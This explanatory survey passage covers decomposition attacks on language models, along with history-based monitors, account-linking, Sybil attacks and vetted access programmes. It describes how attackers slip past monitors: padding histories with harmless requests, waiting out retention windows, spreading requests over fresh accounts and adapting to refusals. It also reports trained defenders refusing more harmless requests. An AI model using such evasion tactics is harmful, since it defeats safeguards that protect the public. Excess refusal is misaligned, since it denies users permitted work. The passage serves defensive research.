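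Four language models then compared the combined results in pairs and chose the one that would help more with the goal. Within both the Qwen and Gemma families, these judges tended to choose the larger models' answers. But the judges often disagreed with each other. When they compared GPT-5.2 with the largest Qwen model, at least three of the four agreed on 81 percent of the goals, but all four agreed on only 21 percent.

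A separate score, for how convincing and specific the results were, is harder to interpret. Even the smallest model averaged 0.85 out of 1, but a convincing, specific text can still be wrong, and no human experts checked the results. Liao and colleagues also didn't compare decomposition with direct requests, so we can't tell from their study how much the splitting added.

Neither study measured how often people use decomposition. Brown and colleagues cite company reports of people spreading misuse over many ordinary-looking requests, but these reports don't show how common the practice is. Liao and colleagues note that an estimate would require private usage records, which they did not have. A provider has such records but would still have to work out which requests belong together.

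## Can a model provider judge requests by their history?

A provider can judge requests by their history, and for some requests it must do so to be both safe and useful. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved both points for a simplified conversation and worked out how much a perfect monitor would have to remember and check. They assume that the provider can see everything the attacker asks, as it can when all the requests come from one known user. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that a monitor may never see the relevant history when people spread requests over many accounts.

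### Why recent requests may not be enough

Suppose Dodd's college gives its staff a language model assistant that may report payroll totals but must not reveal anyone's salary. A user asks what the eleven employees other than Dodd earn in total. The answer is useful and harmless if the user is planning a budget, but a snooper who already has the total for all twelve can subtract to find Dodd's salary.

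A filter that sees only the current request has to treat the planner and the snooper alike. If it answers with probability p, the snooper learns the salary with probability p. Perfect safety requires p to be zero, and then the planner never gets an answer. A filter that tolerates a 1 percent chance of disclosure can help the planner only 1 percent of the time. This tradeoff applies only to requests that are useful after one history and complete a harmful disclosure after another. But if every useful conversation depends on such a request, a perfectly safe filter of this kind can't help anyone.

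Showing the filter the last 50 requests doesn't solve the problem in general. The snooper could ask for the total for all twelve, then ask 50 ordinary questions, and only then ask about the eleven. The planner could ask about holidays first and then send the same requests as the snooper. When each of them asks about the eleven, the filter gets the same window and must again treat them alike. La Malfa and colleagues proved that this can happen with any fixed window shorter than the conversation. Their window contains only the user's requests, because the model's replies could carry information about older requests into it.

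### A running summary

The monitor can keep a running summary instead of the whole conversation and update it after every exchange. La Malfa and colleagues call this summary a watchman. It only needs to retain enough to tell whether answering the current request is safe. An answer is unsafe if harm could follow even if the model refuses every later request.

La Malfa and colleagues proved that such a monitor can prevent all harm and still be useful, under four conditions. If answering is safe after one history and unsafe after another, the two histories must have different summaries. Refusing every request must never cause harm. If several honest users have the same summary and send the same request, one reply must be useful to all of them. Finally, honest users must never need an answer when answering is unsafe.

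The proof starts from the last request the model answered. The summary marked that answer as safe, so no harm could follow if the model refused every later request, which it did. If the model never answered any request, there was also no harm, because refusing everything is harmless.

The condition about honest users is the hardest to meet. A payroll manager may need both totals and ask for them in the same words as the snooper. The provider can't tell the two apart by their request history, so it must refuse both or find out who is asking in some other way.

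### Memory and checks

The summary may need a very large number of possible states. Suppose a harmful whole has m fragments, all of them necessary, and users A and B hold different sets of fragments but have the same summary. One of them, say A, must hold a fragment that B lacks. If both now ask for every fragment A is missing, A completes the set and B doesn't, but the monitor would treat them the same way and so make a mistake about one of them. To avoid this, it needs a separate state for each possible set, or 2^m in all.

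With 20 fragments, the monitor needs only 20 yes/no entries, one per fragment, to record which of the 1,048,576 possible states a user is in. In general, m bits of memory per user are enough for m fragments.

Checking can take much more work. Suppose the monitor has stored N items and can learn whether a combination is harmful only by running a yes-or-no test on it. If harmful combinations follow no pattern, a "no" for one doesn't help rule out any other, so the monitor may have to test all 2^N, which is more than a billion for 30 items. Even if it chooses combinations at random and accepts a wrong verdict a third of the time, it still needs at least a third as many tests on average.

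Checking the full set of pieces once is enough, without checking every combination, if adding pieces never makes a harmful set safe. Any harmful combination would then make the full set harmful, so a safe full set can't contain one. The assumption is reasonable for people, who can ignore pieces they don't need. It is less reliable for the checking software, which may overlook a harmful combination in a mass of irrelevant text.

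A large number of states doesn't make a monitor hard to train, either. Suppose the harmful whole consists of an unknown selection from 100 known fragments. A program can estimate this selection by listing the fragments that appear in every history labelled unsafe. By La Malfa and colleagues' formula, about 7,400 labelled histories give 99 percent confidence of at least 99 percent accuracy on similar histories. However, an attacker can search for the cases the program gets wrong.

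A monitor's average detection rate doesn't guarantee safety. La Malfa and colleagues show that the chance of failure over N requests is at most N times the monitor's miss rate on the history it handles worst. If that rate is 0.1 percent, the chance of failure over 100 requests is at most 10 percent. But if the monitor always misses one particular dangerous history, the rate is 100 percent, however well it does on the rest.

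### Is this the same difficulty as auditing a database?

A model provider's problem is partly the same as a database's. As Dobkin and colleagues argued in 1979, a safe decision depends on what the user has already learned. A compact record of that history can also be enough in both settings. For example, Audit Expert summarizes the sum queries it has answered in a matrix, which can take an enormous number of forms but never has more rows than the database has records.

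The exponential number of checks resembles the coNP-hardness of auditing yes/no data, but the two results are different. La Malfa and colleagues' bound is on the number of checks a monitor needs, however quick each one is. An auditor of yes/no data has to check only the complete history, because more answers never make a disclosed value secret again, but that single check is coNP-hard.

The two results also depend on different assumptions. If P equalled NP, auditing yes/no data would become easy in theory, but the bound on checks would still hold, because it comes from counting combinations and needs no unproved assumption. But the bound applies only while the monitor can't see why a combination is harmful, whereas auditing is hard even though the auditor can read every query and answer.

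Neither result shows that monitoring a language model must take exponential time. A provider can usually submit the full history in one check, but it has no exact test for harm.

### Training a model to resist

La Malfa and colleagues also tried to train models to resist these attacks. One copy of a model learned to split harmful goals across several turns, while another learned to defend against this. A defender rewarded only for safety could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so how often it refuses harmless requests matters as much as how often attacks succeed. The table shows the defender's results against an attacker with no special training, before and after the defender was trained.

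| Model and test | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, held-out tasks | 17.0% → 7.7% | 0.0% → 0.3% |
| Qwen3.6, WildJailbreak | 15.4% → 7.3% | 1.4% → 6.7% |
| Gemma 4, held-out tasks | 63.0% → 48.5% | 0.0% → 5.8% |
| Gemma 4, WildJailbreak | 42.1% → 36.2% | 0.1% → 10.6% |

On the held-out tasks, which came from the same collection as the training tasks, Qwen improved with almost no loss of helpfulness. But on WildJailbreak, a separate collection, the trained model refused about one harmless request in fifteen. Some of the improvement probably came from general caution, because the trained model refused more often even on the first turn, when there was no history to judge. The attacks were also only a few turns long, so the experiment provides little evidence about histories that build up over months.

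### Monitors that use the history

Other researchers add a separate monitor instead of changing the model. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much the history helps such a monitor. Their monitors read simulated transcripts of agents at work and were allowed to flag at most 10 percent of the harmless ones. A monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78 percent of the decomposition attacks, and one that saw the full history caught 96 percent. Many of the attack transcripts must have contained a step that was suspicious on its own, because 78 percent is high for attacks that are supposed to look harmless piece by piece.

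A 10 percent false-alarm rate is also very high for a real service. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. The flags also often came too early. Pramod and colleagues wanted the first flag to fall between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. It did so in 17 percent of the attacks with the full-history monitor, and in 50 percent with the best monitor.

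A long history may not fit into a monitor's input. Brown and colleagues found that monitoring only a window of recent requests failed when attackers added many harmless ones, as the theory predicts. They therefore kept each user's 30 most suspicious requests, however old. Given one harmful and one harmless user, a monitor based on Llama-3-70B rated the harmful one as more suspicious 86 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent when it judged requests separately. Adding harmless requests still raised the number of false alarms considerably. A fragment that looks entirely innocent may also never get into the top 30.

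*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tracks the capabilities each user has acquired instead of ranking requests by suspicion. Experts first list the capabilities that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model marks which of these the session's outputs have supplied, and the system adds them to the user's inventory. It flags the user when the inventory covers a large enough share of the capabilities required for any one kind of attack. The inventory is close to La Malfa and colleagues' m-bit summary, with one entry per component. Repeated or irrelevant sessions add nothing to it, and the system never removes an entry.

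In a test with 336 scenarios, the inventory caught 75 percent of the attacks, compared with 72 percent for picking out the 20 most suspicious messages and 45 percent for judging each session separately. When Isak and Dressman flooded the history with 25 copies of one attack session, the inventory still caught 66 percent, while the 20-message method fell to 43 percent. With 15 copies, the 20-message method did better, so the inventory's advantage is clear only under heavy flooding. The inventory can't detect an attack that the experts haven't analysed, and the test covered only two kinds of harm.

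Liao and colleagues search for related requests instead. They trained a small model to place requests with the same hidden goal close together, even when the topics and wording differ. For each new request, their system retrieves the nearest earlier ones, and a language model judges them as a group. The language model caught 52 percent of harmful cases with one retrieved request and 74 percent with five.

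The search works less well for harmful goals than for harmless ones. When Liao and colleagues hid related requests among 50,000 real ones and added misleading near-matches, the search models they tested ranked a related request first for 88 to 96 percent of the harmless goals but only 51 to 62 percent of the harmful ones.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) also compares each request with stored ones, but it searches all users' requests together because it doesn't rely on user identities. It blocks a request whose apparent goal is close enough to that of an earlier one.

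| Monitor | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues, full history | 96% | Up to 10% of harmless transcripts |
| Isak and Dressman, inventory | 75% | About 5% of flags |
| Liao and colleagues, five retrieved requests | 74% | About 9% of flags |
| Sun and colleagues, shared store | 77% | Under 0.2% of harmless requests |

These false-alarm figures aren't comparable, because each is a share of something different. The share of flags that are wrong depends on how common attacks are, and attacks were far more common in the tests than they would be in ordinary use. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.2 percent per request would give someone who sent 400 harmless requests a 55 percent chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent.

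### The privacy cost

All these monitors require the provider to keep some record of what people ask. Liao and colleagues list consent, retention, access and auditing among the problems a provider would have to solve before using their method. Some providers already store past conversations to personalise replies, but a user who accepts that hasn't necessarily agreed to have those conversations searched for signs of crime.

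Keeping a user's request history also creates an aggregation risk. Separate questions about a medicine, a debt and a divorce lawyer may reveal little, but together they can describe someone's life, and a thief or an investigator who obtained the history could read them all at once.

Deleting old requests reduces this danger but brings back the weakness of a fixed window. If a provider erases everything after 30 days, an attacker can wait 31 days between fragments. An inventory partly solves this, because the provider can delete the conversations and keep only the list of capabilities. But if experts later add a new kind of attack, the provider can't check the deleted conversations for it. The provider also has less evidence to show a user who disputes a flag. And a note that someone has acquired most of the components of a weapon is itself highly sensitive.

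Providers can also find new uses for such records. Isak and Dressman suggest adapting theirs to follow a user's state of mind over weeks or months, so that a provider could intervene before a delusion or crisis leads to self-harm. That might help some people, but the provider would have to keep a running assessment of users' mental health.

False alarms mostly harm honest users. Liao and colleagues warn that their system could retrieve unrelated requests and combine them into a harmful goal that the user never had. Pramod and colleagues describe monitors as a form of surveillance, and found that most of their monitors flagged 28 to 48 percent of conversations in which the agent had refused at the first harmful step. A provider that sent those flagged conversations to human reviewers would expose users' private messages even though its model had already declined to help.

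## What can be done when people share answers or use many accounts?

The surest protection is to treat all users as one person, but honest users then run out of permitted answers. The alternative is to keep a separate history for each user and assume that users don't pool what they learn. Many monitors for language models rely on that assumption. Brown and colleagues, for example, assume that each user has a stable account, though they acknowledge that attackers may switch accounts.

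A shared privacy budget takes the first course. If 100 researchers split one budget equally and each ask for a single count, each count is 100 times as noisy as it would be if every researcher had a separate budget of the same size. But opening more accounts doesn't get anyone around a shared budget, because it limits the total information about the data that the system releases to all accounts. American courts reason similarly when they treat a document released to one requester as released to everyone.

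### Resisting a set number of colluders

In 2003, Jessica Staddon proposed a compromise called dynamic inference control, which Chen (2005) describes in detail in *The inference problem in multilevel secure databases*. It protects a chain of items that together reveal a secret. In one of Chen's examples, the secret is which company supports a project. Users may look up the training course people take for the project, the engineers who attend it, and the company that employs those engineers. Anyone who reads all three can infer the secret.

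The database gives each user a few digital keys. At first a key opens any item in the chain, but once used on one item, it opens only that item. For a chain of m items, each user gets (m − 1)/c keys, where c is the number of colluders the owner wants to resist. Any c users have at most m − 1 keys between them, so they can't open all m items. With seven items and c = 2, each user gets three keys, and two users can read at most six items together. The system only has to check which keys still open an item, so it doesn't slow down as query histories grow.

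But three users could together have nine keys and read all seven items. Staddon handles larger groups with "crowd control", which gives the same key to several users. Once one of them uses it on an item, the others can use it only on that item.

Suppose the project database has four keys. Each user gets either A or B, and either C or D. If the first readers use A and B on the training course and C and D on the list of engineers, no key is left for the employer. Everyone can still read the first two items, but nobody can read the third, not even someone who has read nothing yet. The reasoning is that an item many people have read has probably leaked, so the owner should treat it as public and protect the rest.

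Closing the last item takes more users when there are more keys. Suppose each user gets one key at random from each of two sets of ten. By the formula in Chen's account, once 50 users have read the first two items, another user has about a 99 percent chance of being blocked from reading the third.

The scheme can resist only a limited number of colluders. Every user needs at least one key, so c can't exceed m − 1, which is two for a chain of three items. A larger group that acts before a crowd has formed can still read the whole chain. The owner also has to find every chain in advance. Chen adds that the scheme assumes a fixed set of users. Adding users requires more keys, which weakens crowd control, and cancelling a departing user's keys may lock out others who hold the same ones.

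Chen's own scheme treats all users as one. The database has only m − 1 keys for a chain of m items and keeps them itself. The first m − 1 items that anyone reads stay open to everyone, and the last one is closed to everyone, so users gain nothing by colluding. But the first readers determine which item is closed. An engineer's manager who needs only that item can't get it, and someone could deliberately block an item by reading all the others in its chain. If the closed item belongs to several chains, it is closed in all of them.

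### One person with many names

Staddon's c is a number of people, but a database records only accounts. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) how hard it is to tell whether different accounts belong to different people. He studied peer-to-peer networks, in which computers share work without a central operator, and used the name "Sybil attack" for one participant posing as many. He proved that without a central authority such an attack is always possible, except under conditions that no large network could meet.

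One defence is to make each participant prove that it has its own resources, for instance by solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest computer an honest participant might use, so someone with 1,000 times as much computing power can pass as 1,000 participants. The network also has to test everyone at the same moment, because otherwise a single computer can solve one puzzle after another and collect any number of identities.

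Existing members could vouch for new ones instead. But if the network accepts anyone q members vouch for, q dishonest members can vouch for an unlimited number of fake participants.

A company that runs a language model is a central authority because it issues the accounts, but it may not know who is behind them. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that certification works only if the authority ensures that each participant has exactly one identity, and that Douceur gave no method for doing so.

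### The price of not knowing who combines the answers

Suppose three accounts each ask a model one harmless-looking question. The accounts may belong to three strangers or to one person who will combine the answers. Either way, the provider sees the same accounts send the same requests in the same order and get the same replies, so any monitor must treat the two cases alike.

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Bowen Sun and colleagues worked out how much protection this takes away. They imagined a monitor with unlimited computing power, a record of every request and the account that sent it, and the ability to identify exactly what each answer would contribute to a harmful task. The only information it lacks is who will combine the answers.

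To stop a task, the monitor has to block only one of the components the attacker needs. Suppose ten honest users ask for the same component as the attacker, and the attacker's request is equally likely to be any of the eleven. If the monitor blocks it with probability r, it must also block 10r honest requests on average. It therefore does best to choose, for each task, the component that the fewest honest users request. Adding up those smallest numbers for all the tasks gives D, the number of honest requests it must block to stop every task. If it blocks B honest requests on average, the attacker's chance of completing the least protected task is at least

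1 − B/D.

A monitor can achieve this minimum with a single random choice. With probability B/D, it blocks everyone who asks for the chosen components, and otherwise it blocks nobody.

The theorem applies to an attacker who plans all the requests in advance and tries each one once. It also assumes that each task can be completed in only one way and that no request serves two tasks. Most importantly, it assumes that attack requests and honest requests look alike and come from equally unfamiliar accounts. Some departures from these assumptions help the monitor. When several tasks share a component, blocking it once may stop them all. The monitor can also block a necessary component without refusing any honest requests if no honest user ever asks for it.

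Sun and colleagues applied the formula to 91 programming tasks with 365 components. With one honest request for each component, full protection means blocking one request per task, or 91 of the 365 (24.9 percent). If a provider were willing to block only 1 percent of requests, the attacker would still succeed at least 96 percent of the time.

More honest traffic doesn't change these percentages if it grows equally for every component. Uneven demand does help the monitor. In a larger collection of 11,393 honest requests, some components were much less popular than others, and full protection required blocking 17.5 percent.

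These are shares of the honest requests that match a component, not of all requests. If one honest request in 1,000 matched, blocking 24.9 percent of the matching requests would affect about one honest request in 4,000. A provider might accept that, but the blocked requests would all come from people whose ordinary work overlaps with the harmful tasks. Under full protection, none of these people could get the blocked components.

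### Why familiar users help, and why repeated tries hurt

The monitor can do much better if honest users are recognisable. Suppose most honest requests for a sensitive component come from regular customers who reuse the same accounts, while the attacker's requests come from new accounts. The monitor can then block a new account's first request for that component and answer the regular customers. In the most favourable case, Sun and colleagues found that this stopped every attack while blocking only 0.8 percent of the matching honest requests. When every honest user also had a new account, the same protection meant blocking 17.5 percent of them.

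Real traffic presumably lies between those extremes. The researchers randomly grouped the honest requests into accounts in 800 different ways and allowed the monitor to block 1 percent of them. Attackers succeeded 80 percent of the time in the median case, and between 36 and 91 percent of the time in most of the others.

In all these results, the attacker gets one try. Suppose a task has four components and each request has a 30 percent chance of getting through. An attacker with one try at each component completes the task less than 1 percent of the time, but one with ten tries at each succeeds 89 percent of the time. To prevent this, the monitor has to block at least one component on every try, which also blocks honest users every time they retry.

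With the same 1 percent limit, even the most favourable grouping loses most of its value as the number of tries grows. The attacker's success rises from zero with one try to 37 percent with two and 92 percent with sixteen. Part of this rise comes from counting each blocked try separately, so that an honest user turned away sixteen times counts as sixteen blocked requests. If the limit applied instead to the share of honest jobs that never get an answer, the number of tries wouldn't matter, as long as the monitor blocked every try.

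But the attacker also learns from each attempt. A refusal shows what the monitor lets through, though it doesn't give away a secret as an auditor's refusal can. In a simulation, attackers who adapted to these responses succeeded 99 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for those who didn't. The provider can't learn in the same way, because it never finds out whether it has blocked an attacker or an honest user.

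### A test of ten policies

Sun and colleagues then tested ten policies on synthetic programming tasks that ran only in a closed environment. One policy had no defence, eight were practical monitors, and one was given exact information about what each request contributed. Each policy could block at most 1 percent of matching honest requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated ones. The table shows results on the main test tasks when the attacker had one try. It also includes a comparison that no provider could run.

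| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matching honest requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Best practical monitor within the limits | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Exact record for each account | 100% | 0% |
| Exact record shared by all accounts | 0% | 22.3% |
| Comparison that sees who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

Keeping separate exact records for each account never stops an attacker who uses new accounts. A single exact record shared across accounts stops every attack, but it also blocks more than a fifth of the matching honest requests.

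The practical monitors did no better on tasks unlike those they had trained on. When many honest users wanted the same components, the monitors that stayed within the limits let through at least 99 percent of attacks after one try and all attacks after two. One monitor reduced successful attacks to 2.5 percent on the new tasks, but only by blocking 65 percent of the matching honest requests. TwinGate, which had caught 77 percent of attacks in its own test, stopped none at the setting that met both limits. This test was probably harder for it because many honest users wanted exactly what the attacker wanted.

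Most of the monitors could reliably tell a request for a component from an unrelated one. But they did little better than chance at telling attackers from honest users once the researchers removed a stock phrase that began every honest request. Some had seemed able to tell them apart before the phrase was removed.

The design largely guaranteed that result. For each component, the researchers took a set of equivalent requests and assigned the attacker's role to each in turn, so the wording couldn't reveal the attacker. This fairly measures what happens when attackers look ordinary, but it can't show how often they do. Real attackers may be careless, and nobody has published data on how honest users' sensitive requests are spread over accounts.

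### Checking identities

A provider can't tell from the text of a request who will combine the answers, so it needs other evidence or has to make new accounts harder to get. Sun and colleagues suggest measures including reliable links between accounts, payment, rate limits, and a record of good behaviour.

Charging for accounts is the simplest of these, but Douceur's argument about computing power applies to money too. An attack that needs 20 accounts at $20 each costs $400, which may deter a curious teenager but not a criminal group. The fee also shuts out honest users who can't afford it. Requiring a long record of ordinary use works against attackers in a hurry, but patient ones can build such a record.

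OpenAI combines identity checks with vetted access in Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity specialists. It began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August the company introduced two levels, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*. Members of Daybreak Blue can use general models with fewer refusals for defensive work. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says that Daybreak Red, which offers specialised models for more advanced work, requires separate approval.

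Individuals who want OpenAI's trusted cyber access have to pass a government ID check, Biometric Update reported in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key, which existing members had to register by 1 October 2026, according to OpenAI's help page.

Vetted access can help a provider recognise honest specialists. If most people with a legitimate need for a sensitive component have vetted accounts, the provider can refuse it to everyone else while turning away far fewer legitimate users. The provider must actually refuse it, though, because vetting specialists does not stop someone from collecting harmless-looking answers that ordinary accounts still receive.

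Identity checks can stop one person from posing as five, but they also can't stop five different people from sharing what they learn. A security key makes it harder for a thief to use a specialist's account, but the specialist can still pass the answers on. The provider therefore still has to answer Staddon's question of how many colluders to plan for.

### What vetting costs honest users

Some people with good reasons to join still can't, because OpenAI rejects applicants under 18 and Daybreak isn't available in every region. Support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. An independent researcher who is wrongly rejected therefore has little to argue against, much like a requester who has to challenge a mosaic claim without seeing the document.

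Approved members can also lose access through mistakes. OpenAI acknowledged a technical error in its verification process had led it to remove some individual members of Daybreak Blue. It apologised and asked them to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access. A member who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the whole account permanently.

Organisations apply through a different route, and OpenAI makes their answers on the application form part of the contract. An employee of a large security firm may therefore get access through their employer's agreement, while a freelancer doing the same work has to submit personal documents.

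Identity checks reduce privacy most for people whose requests are most sensitive. Once a provider has checked someone's identity, it can connect their legal name to a long history of questions about security flaws. It can also link that person's separate accounts, which is the purpose of the check, but the combined history reveals more if it leaks.

Vetting may also mean giving up other privacy protections. When OpenAI expanded the programme for its GPT-5.4-Cyber model, it said it might limit access for customers whose data it doesn't retain, according to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*. By November, these customers had to set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing and use an approved internet address to get the newer GPT-6 Cyber.

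In principle, a system can limit what people deduce without knowing what they ask. In *Private Inference Control*, Woodruff and Staddon (2004) proposed a way for a database to deny queries that would complete an inference, without learning what the user is asking. This would reduce the loss of privacy from keeping query histories, but a user could still start again with a second account. Sun and colleagues mention privacy-protecting credentials as another possibility. These might, for example, let users prove they are distinct people without giving their names, though several real people could still collude.

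### Controlling what happens to the answers

A provider doesn't need to know who is asking if it can control what people do with the answers. For example, it could let a model work on a program inside a closed environment and return only the finished result. The user would never receive the separate components, so they couldn't combine them elsewhere. Sun and colleagues list such environments, restricted tools and permissions for specific purposes among the measures that their theorem doesn't rule out.

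Daybreak has some of these features. OpenAI limits its use to systems that users own, operate or have explicit permission to test. Even approved users can be refused when a request looks offensive or too ambiguous. But a provider can rely on a user's promise about how they will use an answer only to the extent that it can check that promise. A test on a customer's own server can look the same to the provider as a test on a stranger's.

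This kind of control suits work that a model can carry out itself, such as testing a program, but not a student who wants to understand how something works. The student needs the explanation itself, and once they have read it, the provider can't take it back or stop anyone from copying it. Checking each answer before sending it delays every user, because the provider has to hold back the text until the check is complete, and the check still doesn't reveal who else will read the answer.
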